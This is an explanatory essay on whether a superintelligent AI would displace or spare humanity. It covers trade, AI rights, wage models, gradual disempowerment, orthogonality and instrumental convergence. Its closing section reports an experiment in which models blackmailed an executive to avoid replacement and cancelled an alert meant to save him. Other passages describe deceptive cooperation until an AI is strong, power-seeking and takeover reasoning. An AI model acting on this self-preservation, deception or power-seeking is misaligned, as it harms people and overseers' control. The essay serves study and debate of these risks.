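| What the AI does | Its gain per hour of human work |
|---|---|
| Leaves the person alone | 0 |
| Trades at 1.5 A per B | 0.5 A |
| Takes the person's B without paying | 2 A |
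| Takes the land and energy | 3 A |

The AI gains six times as much by taking the land as by trading. It also gains more than it would by forcing the person to work for nothing, because an hour of human work can save it at most 2 A. The table leaves out losses from a fight, and trade remains the better choice if the AI would lose more than 2.5 A in seizing the land for each hour of work lost.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky answers people who say that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the solar system has plenty of room. Earth intercepts about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. The same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who asks. Yudkowsky argues that people couldn't expect to buy the sunlight either, because they would have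 to use it to make something the superintelligence valued more than whatever it could make with the same light, which he thinks would be rather odd.

He adds that Europeans who reached the Americas could have traded peacefully with the people living there, but often took the land instead because it was worth more to them than the inhabitants' labour. He also notes that comparative advantage did not save horses when motor vehicles arrived. A horse could still have pulled a cart at some price, but that price did not always cover the cost of its hay. Ricardo's calculation assumes that both partners survive, whatever they earn.

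Yudkowsky says the sunlight comparison is meant to refute only the claim that the size of the solar system would protect people from a superintelligence with no interest in them. It doesn't show that a superintelligence would want all the sunlight. He argues for that separately, based on how companies train AI. Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy had raised a similar problem with trade in *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2015), a survey of proposals for dealing with advanced AI. They wrote that a powerful enough system might do better by replacing its trading partners than by trading with them. In the example above, the replacement would be a machine that used the person's land and energy to make 3 A.

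If the person owns the land and the AI respects that, the AI might pay almost 3 A an hour to rent it, about twice what the person could earn by working. The rent would give the person a comfortable income, although the AI would also have a motive to steal the land. People who own nothing would be in the horse's position, earning 1.5 A an hour while machines bid up the price of food.

### Ants

People who doubt that trade would protect humanity often say that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) replied in *We Don't Trade with Ants* that this is because humans can't tell an ant what the job is or promise it a reward, an obstacle that wouldn't apply to AI. Ants could otherwise do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning the inside of pipes, finding leaks and chasing other insects off crops.

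Grace estimated what it would cost to hire ants as cleaners. A colony of a million ants eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, or $3 worth of sugar, so $5 a day might tempt it away from foraging. A colony of meat ants can strip about 70 grams a day from a small carcass, which is probably more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. A human cleaner costs about $35 an hour, so ants would be cheaper if they could negotiate.

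An AI can talk to people, so it could make deals with them. Grace notes that even somebody with no useful skills has something to offer, and people could agree to get out of a superintelligence's way. Similarly, ants that understood "leave the house and we'll put honey in the garden" would save the householder the trouble of killing them. But such a deal is worth only the effort the system saves by not removing people by force, so its value falls as the system gets stronger. The ants in Grace's example also have to give up the house. Grace concedes that people may eventually be less useful to AI than ants could be to humans, since ants can at least do things that humans can't.

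### Giving AI systems rights

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that changing the law could make peaceful trade more attractive. AI systems are currently property. Their owners can switch them off or retrain them at will, and the systems can't own anything or enforce a promise. A system with its own goals would have reason to attack before people changed or deleted it, and people who realised this would have reason to attack first. Both sides would be better off at peace, but neither could trust the other to keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein propose that capable AI systems should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. The two sides could then make many small deals, and each would lose the benefit of future deals if it attacked.

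The earlier numbers show how this might work, though they are not Salib and Goldstein's. With legal rights, the AI keeps the 100 A it makes each hour and gains 0.5 A from trade. If it attacks and wins, it has 103 A, and if it loses, it has nothing. Attacking is worthwhile only if

p × 103 > 100.5

where p is its chance of winning. It would need to be about 97.6% sure of success. Without rights, its owner takes the 100 A and the AI has nothing to lose, so even a small chance of winning is worth taking.

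Almost all of this protection comes from letting the AI keep its own output, and hardly any from its trade with people. The protection is also temporary, because a system that can own property can buy robots and power stations that improve its odds of winning, and a system that was 99% sure of winning would attack even if it had full legal rights. Rights for AI would therefore work best while people were still strong enough to enforce their own rights.

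### Wages in Restrepo's model

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale who sits on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic, has modelled what work would be worth after AGI. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) makes two main assumptions. The first is that computers can eventually do every kind of work, including physical work through machines, with a finite amount of computing power. The second is that total computing power keeps growing without limit.

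Restrepo divides work into two types. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, growing food and advancing science, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work can stay the same size without holding back growth, as with crafts, live performance and perhaps, he suggests, academic economics. He proves that machines eventually do all the bottleneck work. If people alone did part of it, that part would stay fixed while everything else expanded, and growth would stall. People may still help with bottleneck work and keep some supplementary work to themselves.

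In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, the economy's output is

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the stock of compute, H is the compute it would take to replicate everything people do, and A is the output from one unit of compute. People and computers are simply added together, so neither needs the other. A worker earns the value of the compute that their work saves. Labour's share of income is H/(Q + H). If H is 100 and Q is also 100, workers receive half of all income. When Q reaches 99,900 they receive 0.1%, even though their total wages are still 100 × A.

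Judging by Restrepo's figures, that process has a long way to go. He cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers together can perform 10²¹. Even at the lower rate, eight billion brains would perform 8 × 10²⁵, which is 80,000 times as many as the computers. But he also cites an estimate that computing could eventually reach 10⁵⁴, when the human contribution would be too small to notice.

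In Restrepo's model, total wages never fall below their level before AGI. To prove this, Restrepo imagines a group of workers who move to a zone without AI and carry on as before. They would produce as much as they used to, and an efficient economy would employ them outside the zone only if their work were worth at least as much there. The proof assumes that only compute and human skill are scarce. Restrepo acknowledges that it fails if land or energy is also scarce, because the zone would have to compete with machines for them, though he expects AI to help expand their supply. He adds that even if they remain scarce, the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would rise, and that people own the land, a condition the trade example also depended on.

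In the model, even high wages might offer little protection. In the earlier example, an AI economy that had become far larger than the human one would make both goods for itself. The price of B would settle at 2 A, the AI's own cost of making one. The person would then get all the benefit of trade and the AI none. Restrepo's title refers to this change. The economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped today, but in an AGI economy nobody would miss them.

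*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model (2025)* changes one of Restrepo's assumptions. Moravec had observed that skills people find easy, such as walking and grasping, are often the hardest for machines. If physical tasks cost much more to automate than cognitive ones, people may keep doing some of them, and labour's share of income can stay above zero however much compute there is. This result depends on people continuing to do some essential physical work indefinitely, and Cotra and Lee disagree about whether that will happen.

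### Losing influence without a revolt

Restrepo's model assumes a competitive economy in which everybody's property is secure. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, ask why institutions would keep protecting people who contributed almost nothing. In their argument, the AI systems could all be obedient, and no superintelligent system has to decide to act against humanity.

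Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well both because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because institutions need people to function. About 60% of US national income has gone to labour for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so companies have to pay people and then sell them things they want. A government that taxes wages needs a healthy and reasonably cooperative workforce. This dependence on people is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

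AI could gradually remove the dependence on human work through decisions that are each sensible. A company that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to one that doesn't. Students stop training for jobs that machines will probably take over, which makes it harder to return that work to people. Employers of human workers have to follow minimum wage and safety rules and pay social security contributions, while few comparable rules apply to AI. Companies that profit from these changes can spend some of the money on shaping laws and public opinion, so as people lose economic influence, they lose political influence too.

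In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live well on investments or government payments while machines make more and more of the decisions and use most of the resources. In the more severe one, machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people can't afford necessities, much as Moravec feared, even though the economy is richer than ever. The rule for weighing the premises doesn't fit either case, because no single decision-maker compares the value of people with the resources needed to support them.

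Binder expects something similar in politics. Governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and he thinks this need has helped keep governments accountable. Rulers funded by oil can often ignore their people, and full automation could put every government in that position. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* goes further. It describes gradual disempowerment as the default even if developers learn to make AI do what its users want, and says humanity would be unlikely to survive the process for long.

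The comparison with oil states also offers some hope. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one. Most rich countries spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work and can't be drafted, partly because pensioners vote. Institutions can evidently keep serving people whose labour they don't need. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and Norway's government still relies on Norwegians to staff its hospitals, police and army. No country has yet had to keep its promises to its citizens while needing work from almost none of them.

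Others reply that people would still own the machines. Restrepo suggests taxing the income from compute and paying everyone a share, or treating compute as a public resource like land. Binder calculates that within a decade or so of full automation, the machines could give everyone the living standard of a wealthy American. Kulveit and colleagues don't deny that there would be enough for everyone, but they question whether people could keep control of the governments and courts that enforce their claims, especially if officials increasingly relied on AI to run them.

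*Why do we need social singularity? (2026)* criticises the theory for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. That assumption needs defending, because building chips and data centres takes stable governments, willing investors and, for now, tens of millions of workers. A society that was failing most of its members might not supply these for long, and unemployed voters could demand limits on automation while employers and armies still needed people. This objection weakens as machines take over the work. People therefore have the most leverage before machines become self-sufficient, when many may see little reason to use it.

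## Whether a more intelligent system would value people

Once machines no longer need human work, people's safety depends largely on whether a superintelligence cares about them. The dispensability argument's third premise is that a superintelligence would not value people for their own sake, which would make v zero in the rule c > w + v + k. This assumption can seem odd, because such a system would understand ethics better than any philosopher.

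### What the orthogonality thesis claims

The usual defence of the premise is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named in his 2012 paper. It holds that an agent of almost any intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal. The name comes from picturing intelligence and goals as two axes at right angles, with a possible agent at almost any point on the graph. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent machine that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

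The thesis is supported by the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot move anybody to act. People who learn that their building is on fire run out only because they also want to live. If Hume was right, a machine could know everything about human suffering and have no wish to reduce it. According to an essay on Oxford University Press's blog (2015), superintelligence could grow out of programs for making paperclips, fighting wars or comforting lonely people, and it would be strange if such different systems all wanted the same things.

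Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. Some beliefs might motivate action by themselves, but a strong enough desire could override them, or a machine might become extremely intelligent without forming such beliefs. He also distinguishes intelligence from rationality in a fuller sense. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it will occur on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit considered this preference irrational, but the man could still be brilliant at planning how to satisfy it.

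The orthogonality thesis concerns only what is possible and gives no probability that a superintelligence would be indifferent to people. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that writers on AI risk defend the claim about possibility and then rely on it as if they had shown that hostile AI was likely. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis does not imply it would be easy to give a superintelligence a chosen goal, whether or not that goal respects people.

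Under the orthogonality thesis, a superintelligence could have almost any goal, but the thesis doesn't show which goals are likely. Similarly, a car can be any colour, but most are white, black or grey because people choose to make and buy those colours. A superintelligence's goals would depend on how somebody built it. MIRI argues separately that a superintelligence is very likely to pursue the wrong goals if researchers build it with anything like their current understanding. That stronger claim needs evidence about how training works, which the orthogonality thesis can't provide.

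### Whether intelligence brings moral insight

Unlike Hume, Immanuel Kant held that a more rational being would understand morality better and be more strongly motivated to act on it. If that is true of machines, a superintelligence would also be exceptionally moral.

Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), rejects this conclusion but takes seriously the argument that more intelligent people usually reason better, and so should also reason better about right and wrong. The philosopher Peter Railton suggests that learning moral values and learning about the rest of the world may depend on each other, partly because psychopaths have some cognitive deficits. Dung also cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported Nazi Germany. According to *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, Aaronson objects that anyone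 who accepts the orthogonality thesis in practice can't regard education as a means of moral improvement.

The scientists are weak evidence about machines because they were human, and many were Jewish or had Jewish friends and colleagues. Education can improve people who already have some sympathy for others by showing them who is suffering and why. Someone with no sympathy would learn the same facts but might use them only to predict what people will do.

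Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept that a superintelligence could escape human control and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal (the orthogonality thesis). But they think the two claims use "intelligence" in different senses. Escaping control would require general intelligence, which includes the ability to step back from a task and ask what matters. The orthogonality thesis holds only for instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding good means to a given end. If so, the two claims don't form a valid argument together.

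Müller and Cannon illustrate this with a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. People who worry about such a machine suppose it could work out that it can't win if somebody turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it couldn't also work out that some things are more important than winning at Go. A person brought up to care only about paperclips could reflect on that goal and give it up, so a system that far outperforms people should be able to do the same.

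The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that such a machine would be able to change its goals, but would almost never want to. He imagines a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which considers whether protecting ecosystems would be a better goal. It can judge "better" only by the number of paperclips, and changing its goal would lead to fewer of them, so it keeps its goal. Häggström concludes that even reflection on goals is a use of instrumental intelligence, and that the argument needs only one sense of "intelligence".

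He allows for exceptions. A stronger machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the first machine adopts the stronger one's goal, and offer 10¹⁷ paperclips if it agrees. The first machine would then give up its goal of having more paperclips, because doing so would result in more paperclips.

Häggström answers the charge that the argument is invalid, but he assumes a machine with one fixed final goal. When a biologist asked him why the machine couldn't recognise a worthier goal and switch, he answered that such a machine would never have had paperclips as its final goal. That makes the claim that a machine would keep its final goal close to true by definition, and Häggström admits to some circularity. Engineers don't write a single final goal into today's language models, so a more capable successor might revise its aims in the untidy way people do, and those revisions might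 also reduce its concern for people.

### If moral truths exist

Häggström accepts that his argument would fail if objective moral truths existed (moral realism), any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them compelled the agent to act on them (a strong form of moral internalism). He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts it but does not rule it out, so he thinks the possibility lowers the risk from superintelligence without removing it.

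Moral realism and internalism are each fairly popular. Dung cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. The real share is probably lower because, as Dung notes, moral realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

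Dung also argues that internalism would not help. Some people can discuss ethics expertly and feel no motivation to behave well. Internalists accept that such people exist, but say that when one of them calls killing wrong, the person isn't making a genuine moral judgement. A superintelligence could similarly give flawless ethical advice while turning everyone into paperclips, and an internalist would say only that it did not sincerely believe its own advice. This seems right if internalism is a claim about what words mean, but it would not answer somebody who claimed that understanding morality causes people or machines to care about it.

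Even a perfectly moral machine might not spare people. Häggström recalls a scenario from Bostrom's 2014 book in which the right thing to do is to maximize pleasure. Human brains produce pleasure very inefficiently, so the machine would have a moral reason to replace people with something that felt more of it. Bostrom suggested a compromise that would leave the Milky Way to people and use the other galaxies to maximize pleasure. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best.

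Dung's positive evidence for orthogonality comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximize reward under a formula that someone else has chosen. Engineers can train a system to excel under almost any such formula, including a pointless one. Some game-playing programs have learned to go in circles forever because that earned points. But Dung leaves open whether every formula could produce the wide range of abilities that a superintelligence needs. If learning to deal with people requires caring about them to some extent, goals and abilities would not be fully independent.

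### Weights and rules

AI companies are trying to train their systems to care about people. If they succeed, the premise of indifference will be false, and Häggström's argument about paperclips will work in people's favour, because a system that cared about people would have reason to keep caring about them.

Regard for people can take two forms. One is a weight, which makes human lives count for something alongside the system's other aims. In the rule for weighing the premises, v is a weight of this kind. Suppose v is 1,000 units, the system no longer needs human work, and acting against people would set its other aims back by 10 units. People are safe while their presence sets those aims back by less than 1,010 units and in danger once it sets them back by more. A large enough gain from acting against people could outweigh any value of v.

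A system could instead follow a rule that forbids harming people, whatever the gain. This would protect people much better if it worked, but someone has to define "harm". Almost every useful action, such as sending out a lorry, carries a tiny risk of killing somebody, so a rule against any risk would stop the system from doing almost anything useful. The rule therefore has to allow risks below some threshold, and these add up. If it permits actions with less than a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone, and the system takes a billion actions a day, it could kill nearly a thousand people a day without breaking the rule.

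A rule against harming people doesn't require the system to help them. The system could obey the rule and still buy up the land that people need for food, unless the definition of harm covered that. It might also build another system that had no such rule. Developers could reduce these problems by combining a rule against killing people with a goal that gives weight to how well people live.

Both approaches depend on whether training produces what the developers intended. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) reported some encouraging results with older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour in a test with fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on Anthropic's written account of how Claude should act and why also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems that behave well. Training directly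 on cases like those in the test improved the test scores, but the models did no better in separate audits.

These experiments suggest that good behaviour carries over to more situations when a model learns the reasons for it. But Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside the models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This matters for superintelligence because no training example can show a system what it is like to have power over everybody.

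### How models rank human lives

Researchers have also tried to measure how much existing models value people. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. The model had to choose the outcome it preferred, answering only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated each question with the options swapped, because models sometimes choose whichever comes first.

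They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which measures how much that utility fluctuates. The probability that the model chooses outcome x over outcome y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If x is ahead by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. Choices that go round in a circle, with x over y, y over z and z over x, would not fit the formula well. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed such a circle.

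To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for each group X,

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

where N is the number of lives and a and b depend on the group. They could then find how many lives in one country had the same utility as a given number in another. If two countries have an a of 1 and their values of b differ by 2.3, the exchange rate is about ten to one, because ln(10) is about 2.3.

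They found that OpenAI's GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of some people. The same model might deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked directly. In 2025, the pseudonymous blogger Arctotherium used a similar method on newer models in *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, and found that only Grok 4 Fast treated people of different races and sexes about equally.

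These figures don't establish that a model places fixed values on lives. The question asks which "implied" state of the world is better, so a model may be responding to what an option suggests about a country as well as to the lives themselves. The format also forces a choice, and Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report in *Randomness, Not Representation* that the main findings did not hold up when a model could say it was indifferent. In their tests of five models, trivial changes such as reversing the order of the answers often changed survey responses by more than the typical difference between countries.

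A model's preferences also vary with its task. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) analyses more than 1.2 million choices by five models in five settings, such as writing a news article or a video script. The models' preferences shifted substantially between settings, which makes it doubtful that each model has a single set of values.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the rankings affect anything else that models do. They first confirmed that seven newer models made consistent choices. They then gave each model writing tasks, including essays and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won a competition. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. Other AI models judged the work without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

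| Version of the prompt | Compared with | How often judges preferred its result |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks highly | Outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to make an effort | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance, so the models did not work harder to save the lives they ranked highest. They did write worse when success would fund something harmful, so the consequences had some effect on their work. Writing quality is only one kind of behaviour, and Zhou and Ackerman cite other research in which models' stated preferences did match their advice about donations. A biased ranking could still matter if a model had to decide who received a medicine.

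Today's models attach some value to human lives and perform worse when their work serves harmful causes, so the measurements do not support the idea that they are indifferent to people. But the measurements are poor evidence that models reliably value people, because the value they assign to lives changes with the wording and the task, and because the models tested have no power over the people they rank.

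### Whether slight concern would be enough

A superintelligence might spare people even if it cared about them only slightly, since Paul Christiano estimates that doing so would take almost none of its resources. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research takes the same view. Companies train their models on an enormous amount of human writing and then reward them for being considerate, so it would be somewhat surprising if the models had no concern for people at all.

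Soares and Yudkowsky doubt that a more intelligent system would care about people in the right way. It might care slightly about something close to human welfare, such as cheerful conversations with grateful users, and it could probably produce those with fewer resources without the people now alive. Even affection can do harm. People's fondness for dogs has kept huge numbers of them alive, but people have also bred pugs for flat faces, which often make it hard for them to breathe.

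If a superintelligence would give up almost nothing by sparing people, a slight concern for them could decide whether it does, but so could a slight reason to be rid of them. For example, it might prefer a tidier planet or want to use people in experiments. Christiano's argument therefore requires the system's concern for people to outweigh all its small reasons for harming them, as well as the value of the resources it would give up by sparing them.

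How a system adds up lives also matters. On the logarithmic curve that Mazeika and colleagues used, going from one person to two adds as much value as going from four billion to eight billion. If the curve held for such large numbers, a world with 8 million people would keep about 70% of the value gained in going from one person to 8 billion. A system with those values would try hard to prevent extinction but might let almost everyone die if keeping them all alive took a lot of resources. A rule against killing anyone would not have this weakness.

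### Living at a master's pleasure

The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks that an AI's kindness would not be enough even if developers could guarantee it. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) starts from a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. Much work on AI safety is in effect an attempt to make sure that the owner is kind, but Sparrow objects that people would still be pets.

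He relies on Philip Pettit's account of freedom, from the republican tradition in political philosophy. In this account, a person is unfree whenever someone else can interfere arbitrarily in their choices, even if they never do. For example, a slave whose master never gives an order is still unfree. Pettit's test of freedom is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. People living under a superintelligence would have reason to flatter it, much as dogs try to please whoever feeds them.

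A government also has power over its citizens, but Sparrow thinks this is compatible with freedom if they can challenge its decisions and, if necessary, overthrow it. People usually assume that a superintelligence could defeat any such attempt. A promise that it would never want to harm people doesn't solve the problem, because it could still harm them if it wanted to. Its designers would have to make it incapable of wanting to, and Sparrow doubts that they could. Even if they did, its fixed idea of what is good for people might be wrong. He concludes that if superintelligence is a real possibility, people should reconsider whether to do AI research at all.

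Sparrow's argument explains why a comfortable life under a superintelligence could still be a serious loss, and why benevolence alone would not make it acceptable. It is less useful for comparing bad outcomes. For example, the citizens of a small country next to a much stronger one may also be unfree by Pettit's standard, but they still care a great deal whether their neighbour invades.

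## Whether a system would have the motive and the power to act against people

The last two premises of the dispensability argument concern motive and power. One is that people use resources a superintelligence could use, or that they might interfere with it. The other is that the superintelligence is able to remove or displace people.

### Means that suit almost any end

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means. He lists five: staying in existence, keeping their final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving their technology and acquiring resources. A machine whose only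 goal was to calculate digits of pi would have reason to seek all five. It would stop calculating if somebody switched it off or gave it another goal, and it could produce more digits with more computers.

Bostrom qualifies these claims. An agent may not need much intelligence of its own if it has reliable expert advisers. He also mentions the sea squirt, which digests part of its brain after settling permanently on a rock. An agent might change its final goals if that made others trust it enough to trade. It also has less reason to seize resources if it lacks the technology to collect them easily, or if equally powerful rivals already hold them.

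A modest goal doesn't necessarily remove the motive. Bostrom imagines a machine that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check the count again and again. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the machine would carry on as long as it had nothing better to do. Even a tiny penalty for using resources would stop it, because if the first check leaves a one-in-a-million chance of a mistake, further checks can add at most a millionth of the goal's value. This works only if developers can make a system care about the penalty.

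### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a mathematical version of the idea in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They studied simplified worlds in which an agent moves between a limited number of states and collects a reward in each. A goal specifies the reward for each state. They asked which moves would be best for most goals.

Suppose an agent can either switch itself off for good or stay on and choose one of three permanent outcomes, A, B or C. It cares only about which outcome it ends up with. If its goal gives the four outcomes (off, A, B and C) different rewards, such as 4, 3, 2 and 1, those rewards can be assigned in 24 ways.

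| First move | Where the agent can end up | Arrangements in which this move is best |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off | Off | 6 of 24 |
| Stay on | A, B or C | 18 of 24 |

Switching off is best only if "off" gets the highest reward. If staying on led to 99 outcomes instead of three, switching off would be best in only 1% of arrangements. The theorem covers much more complicated worlds, but its conclusion is weaker. If one branch contains a copy of everything the other offers, then for any goal, at least as many ways of arranging its rewards among the outcomes favour the larger branch as favour the smaller one.

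Turner and colleagues define the power an agent has in a state s as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the total reward from the best possible plan, and R(s) is the reward for starting in s, which the agent cannot affect. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. E is the average over goals, and the fraction in front converts a total into a reward per step. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the "off" state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The state where the agent chooses between A, B and C has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

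The move that brings more power is not always the best one. In one of the paper's examples, it is best for only a third of random goals, because the others have a more direct route. Turner and colleagues caution that their results do not prove that a superintelligence would seek power. The theorem assumes an agent that can see everything relevant and always chooses the best plan. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) reports that later work extended the results to some agents that choose imperfectly and some that learn their goals.

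### What the theorem leaves out

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three claims. Power may be useful for many goals, and agents may therefore pursue it, but a catastrophe requires them to pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. Money, for example, would help most people achieve their goals, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. Thorstad argues that the theorem doesn't show that agents would pursue power to the point of catastrophe, because it defines power as being well placed to achieve one's goals, and an agent that wanted to save the whales would seek that too.

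Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about real agents by rearranging rewards. Suppose a man values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the two values were swapped, he would rob her. If he could also blackmail or murder her, most arrangements of his values would favour a crime, but he would be no more likely to commit one. Developers also don't assign goals at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but warn that a goal without bad incentives may be hard to specify.

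Thorstad also objects by replacing the "off" state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep forever. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most arrangements of rewards favour going there, so developers could solve the problem by offering Dreamland to every AI. But if a clever agent would see that all those states are much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to what it would do. This is a serious objection to using the theorem as a forecast. It is a weaker objection to Bostrom's informal argument, in which agents seek resources because they are useful. An agent calculating pi would want more computers because they help with the calculation, however many ways of counting sheep it was offered.

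In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's desires would be random, and still finds little support for predictions of catastrophe. Given a single choice between two options, random desires are equally likely to favour either. With more options or a series of choices, Gallow finds that random desires are biased towards leaving less to chance, keeping one's desires and having more choices later. For example, suppose an agent can either keep its desires and then choose between two prizes, or change its desires so that it will take the first prize. If it values the three possible results at random, then two times out of three the result it values most will involve keeping its desires.

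An agent can be biased towards having more choices without having an urge to survive. Gallow imagines an agent that can either end a game safely or play Russian roulette, and that gets the same choice again each time it survives. If its desires are random, they will usually favour playing, because playing leads to more possible futures. Gallow adds that a bias towards an outcome can still leave it very unlikely. People asked for a number up to a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but they rarely choose either.

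*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives a partial defence of convergence. It proves that neither power nor any other convergent goal can rank all of an agent's options, but argues that convergence predicts behaviour better when an agent has a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. A superintelligence might have that chance, unlike today's systems. Bostrom warns that a machine could cooperate while cooperation served its goal, then act against people once it expected to do better without them. Good behaviour by a weak system is therefore only limited evidence of how a strong one would behave.

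Other philosophers question particular steps in the argument. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Even if they are right, a system could resist having its goals changed.

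### Dominance and evolution

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI researcher Yann LeCun think people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with ambition. Human intelligence evolved among animals that competed for food, mates and rank, so people have both intelligence and a desire to dominate. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that machines have no such history and need not want to dominate anybody.

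Stuart Russell replies that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". A robot sent for coffee has a reason to stay on even without a survival instinct, because it can't bring the coffee if somebody switches it off. The same reasoning applies to the agent in the tree above, which has no evolutionary history.

But this reply supports only a limited motive because, as *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* points out, the robot has a reason to survive only until it has fetched the coffee. It would need a much broader goal for controlling the world to be worthwhile. In a 2019 online debate with Russell, LeCun said that only very foolish designers would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. By then, the two men were disagreeing more about engineering than about evolution.

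The evolutionary argument also fits language models less well than earlier kinds of AI. Language models learn from human writing, which includes a great deal about ambition, revenge and the fear of death. A model could imitate these motives without having evolved them.

### Many services instead of one agent

Eric Drexler questions whether a superintelligence has to be an agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described a collection of AI services that could together do everything a superintelligence could. Each would have a limited task, such as designing chips, writing software or checking the results, and none would need a plan for the world. Gallow similarly asks why a system that plays chess, writes emails and directs air traffic should have to want anything.

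Drexler's design seems possible, but customers also want systems that can take a broad instruction and work alone for hours. Companies already build such systems, which have to form plans and overcome obstacles but need not have goals that outlast their tasks. An agent that repairs a website and then stops is very different from one whose goal is to fill the galaxy with computers, and it is an open question whether commercial pressure to build the first kind will lead to the second.

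### Blackmail at an invented company

Researchers have tested whether existing models will harm people to achieve a goal. For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies control of an email account at a fictional firm. In the best-known scenario, the model learned from emails that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

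In a more extreme scenario, the executive was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the alert that would bring help. Most of the models were willing to cancel it. Anthropic called this setup extremely contrived and said it had seen no such behaviour in real use.

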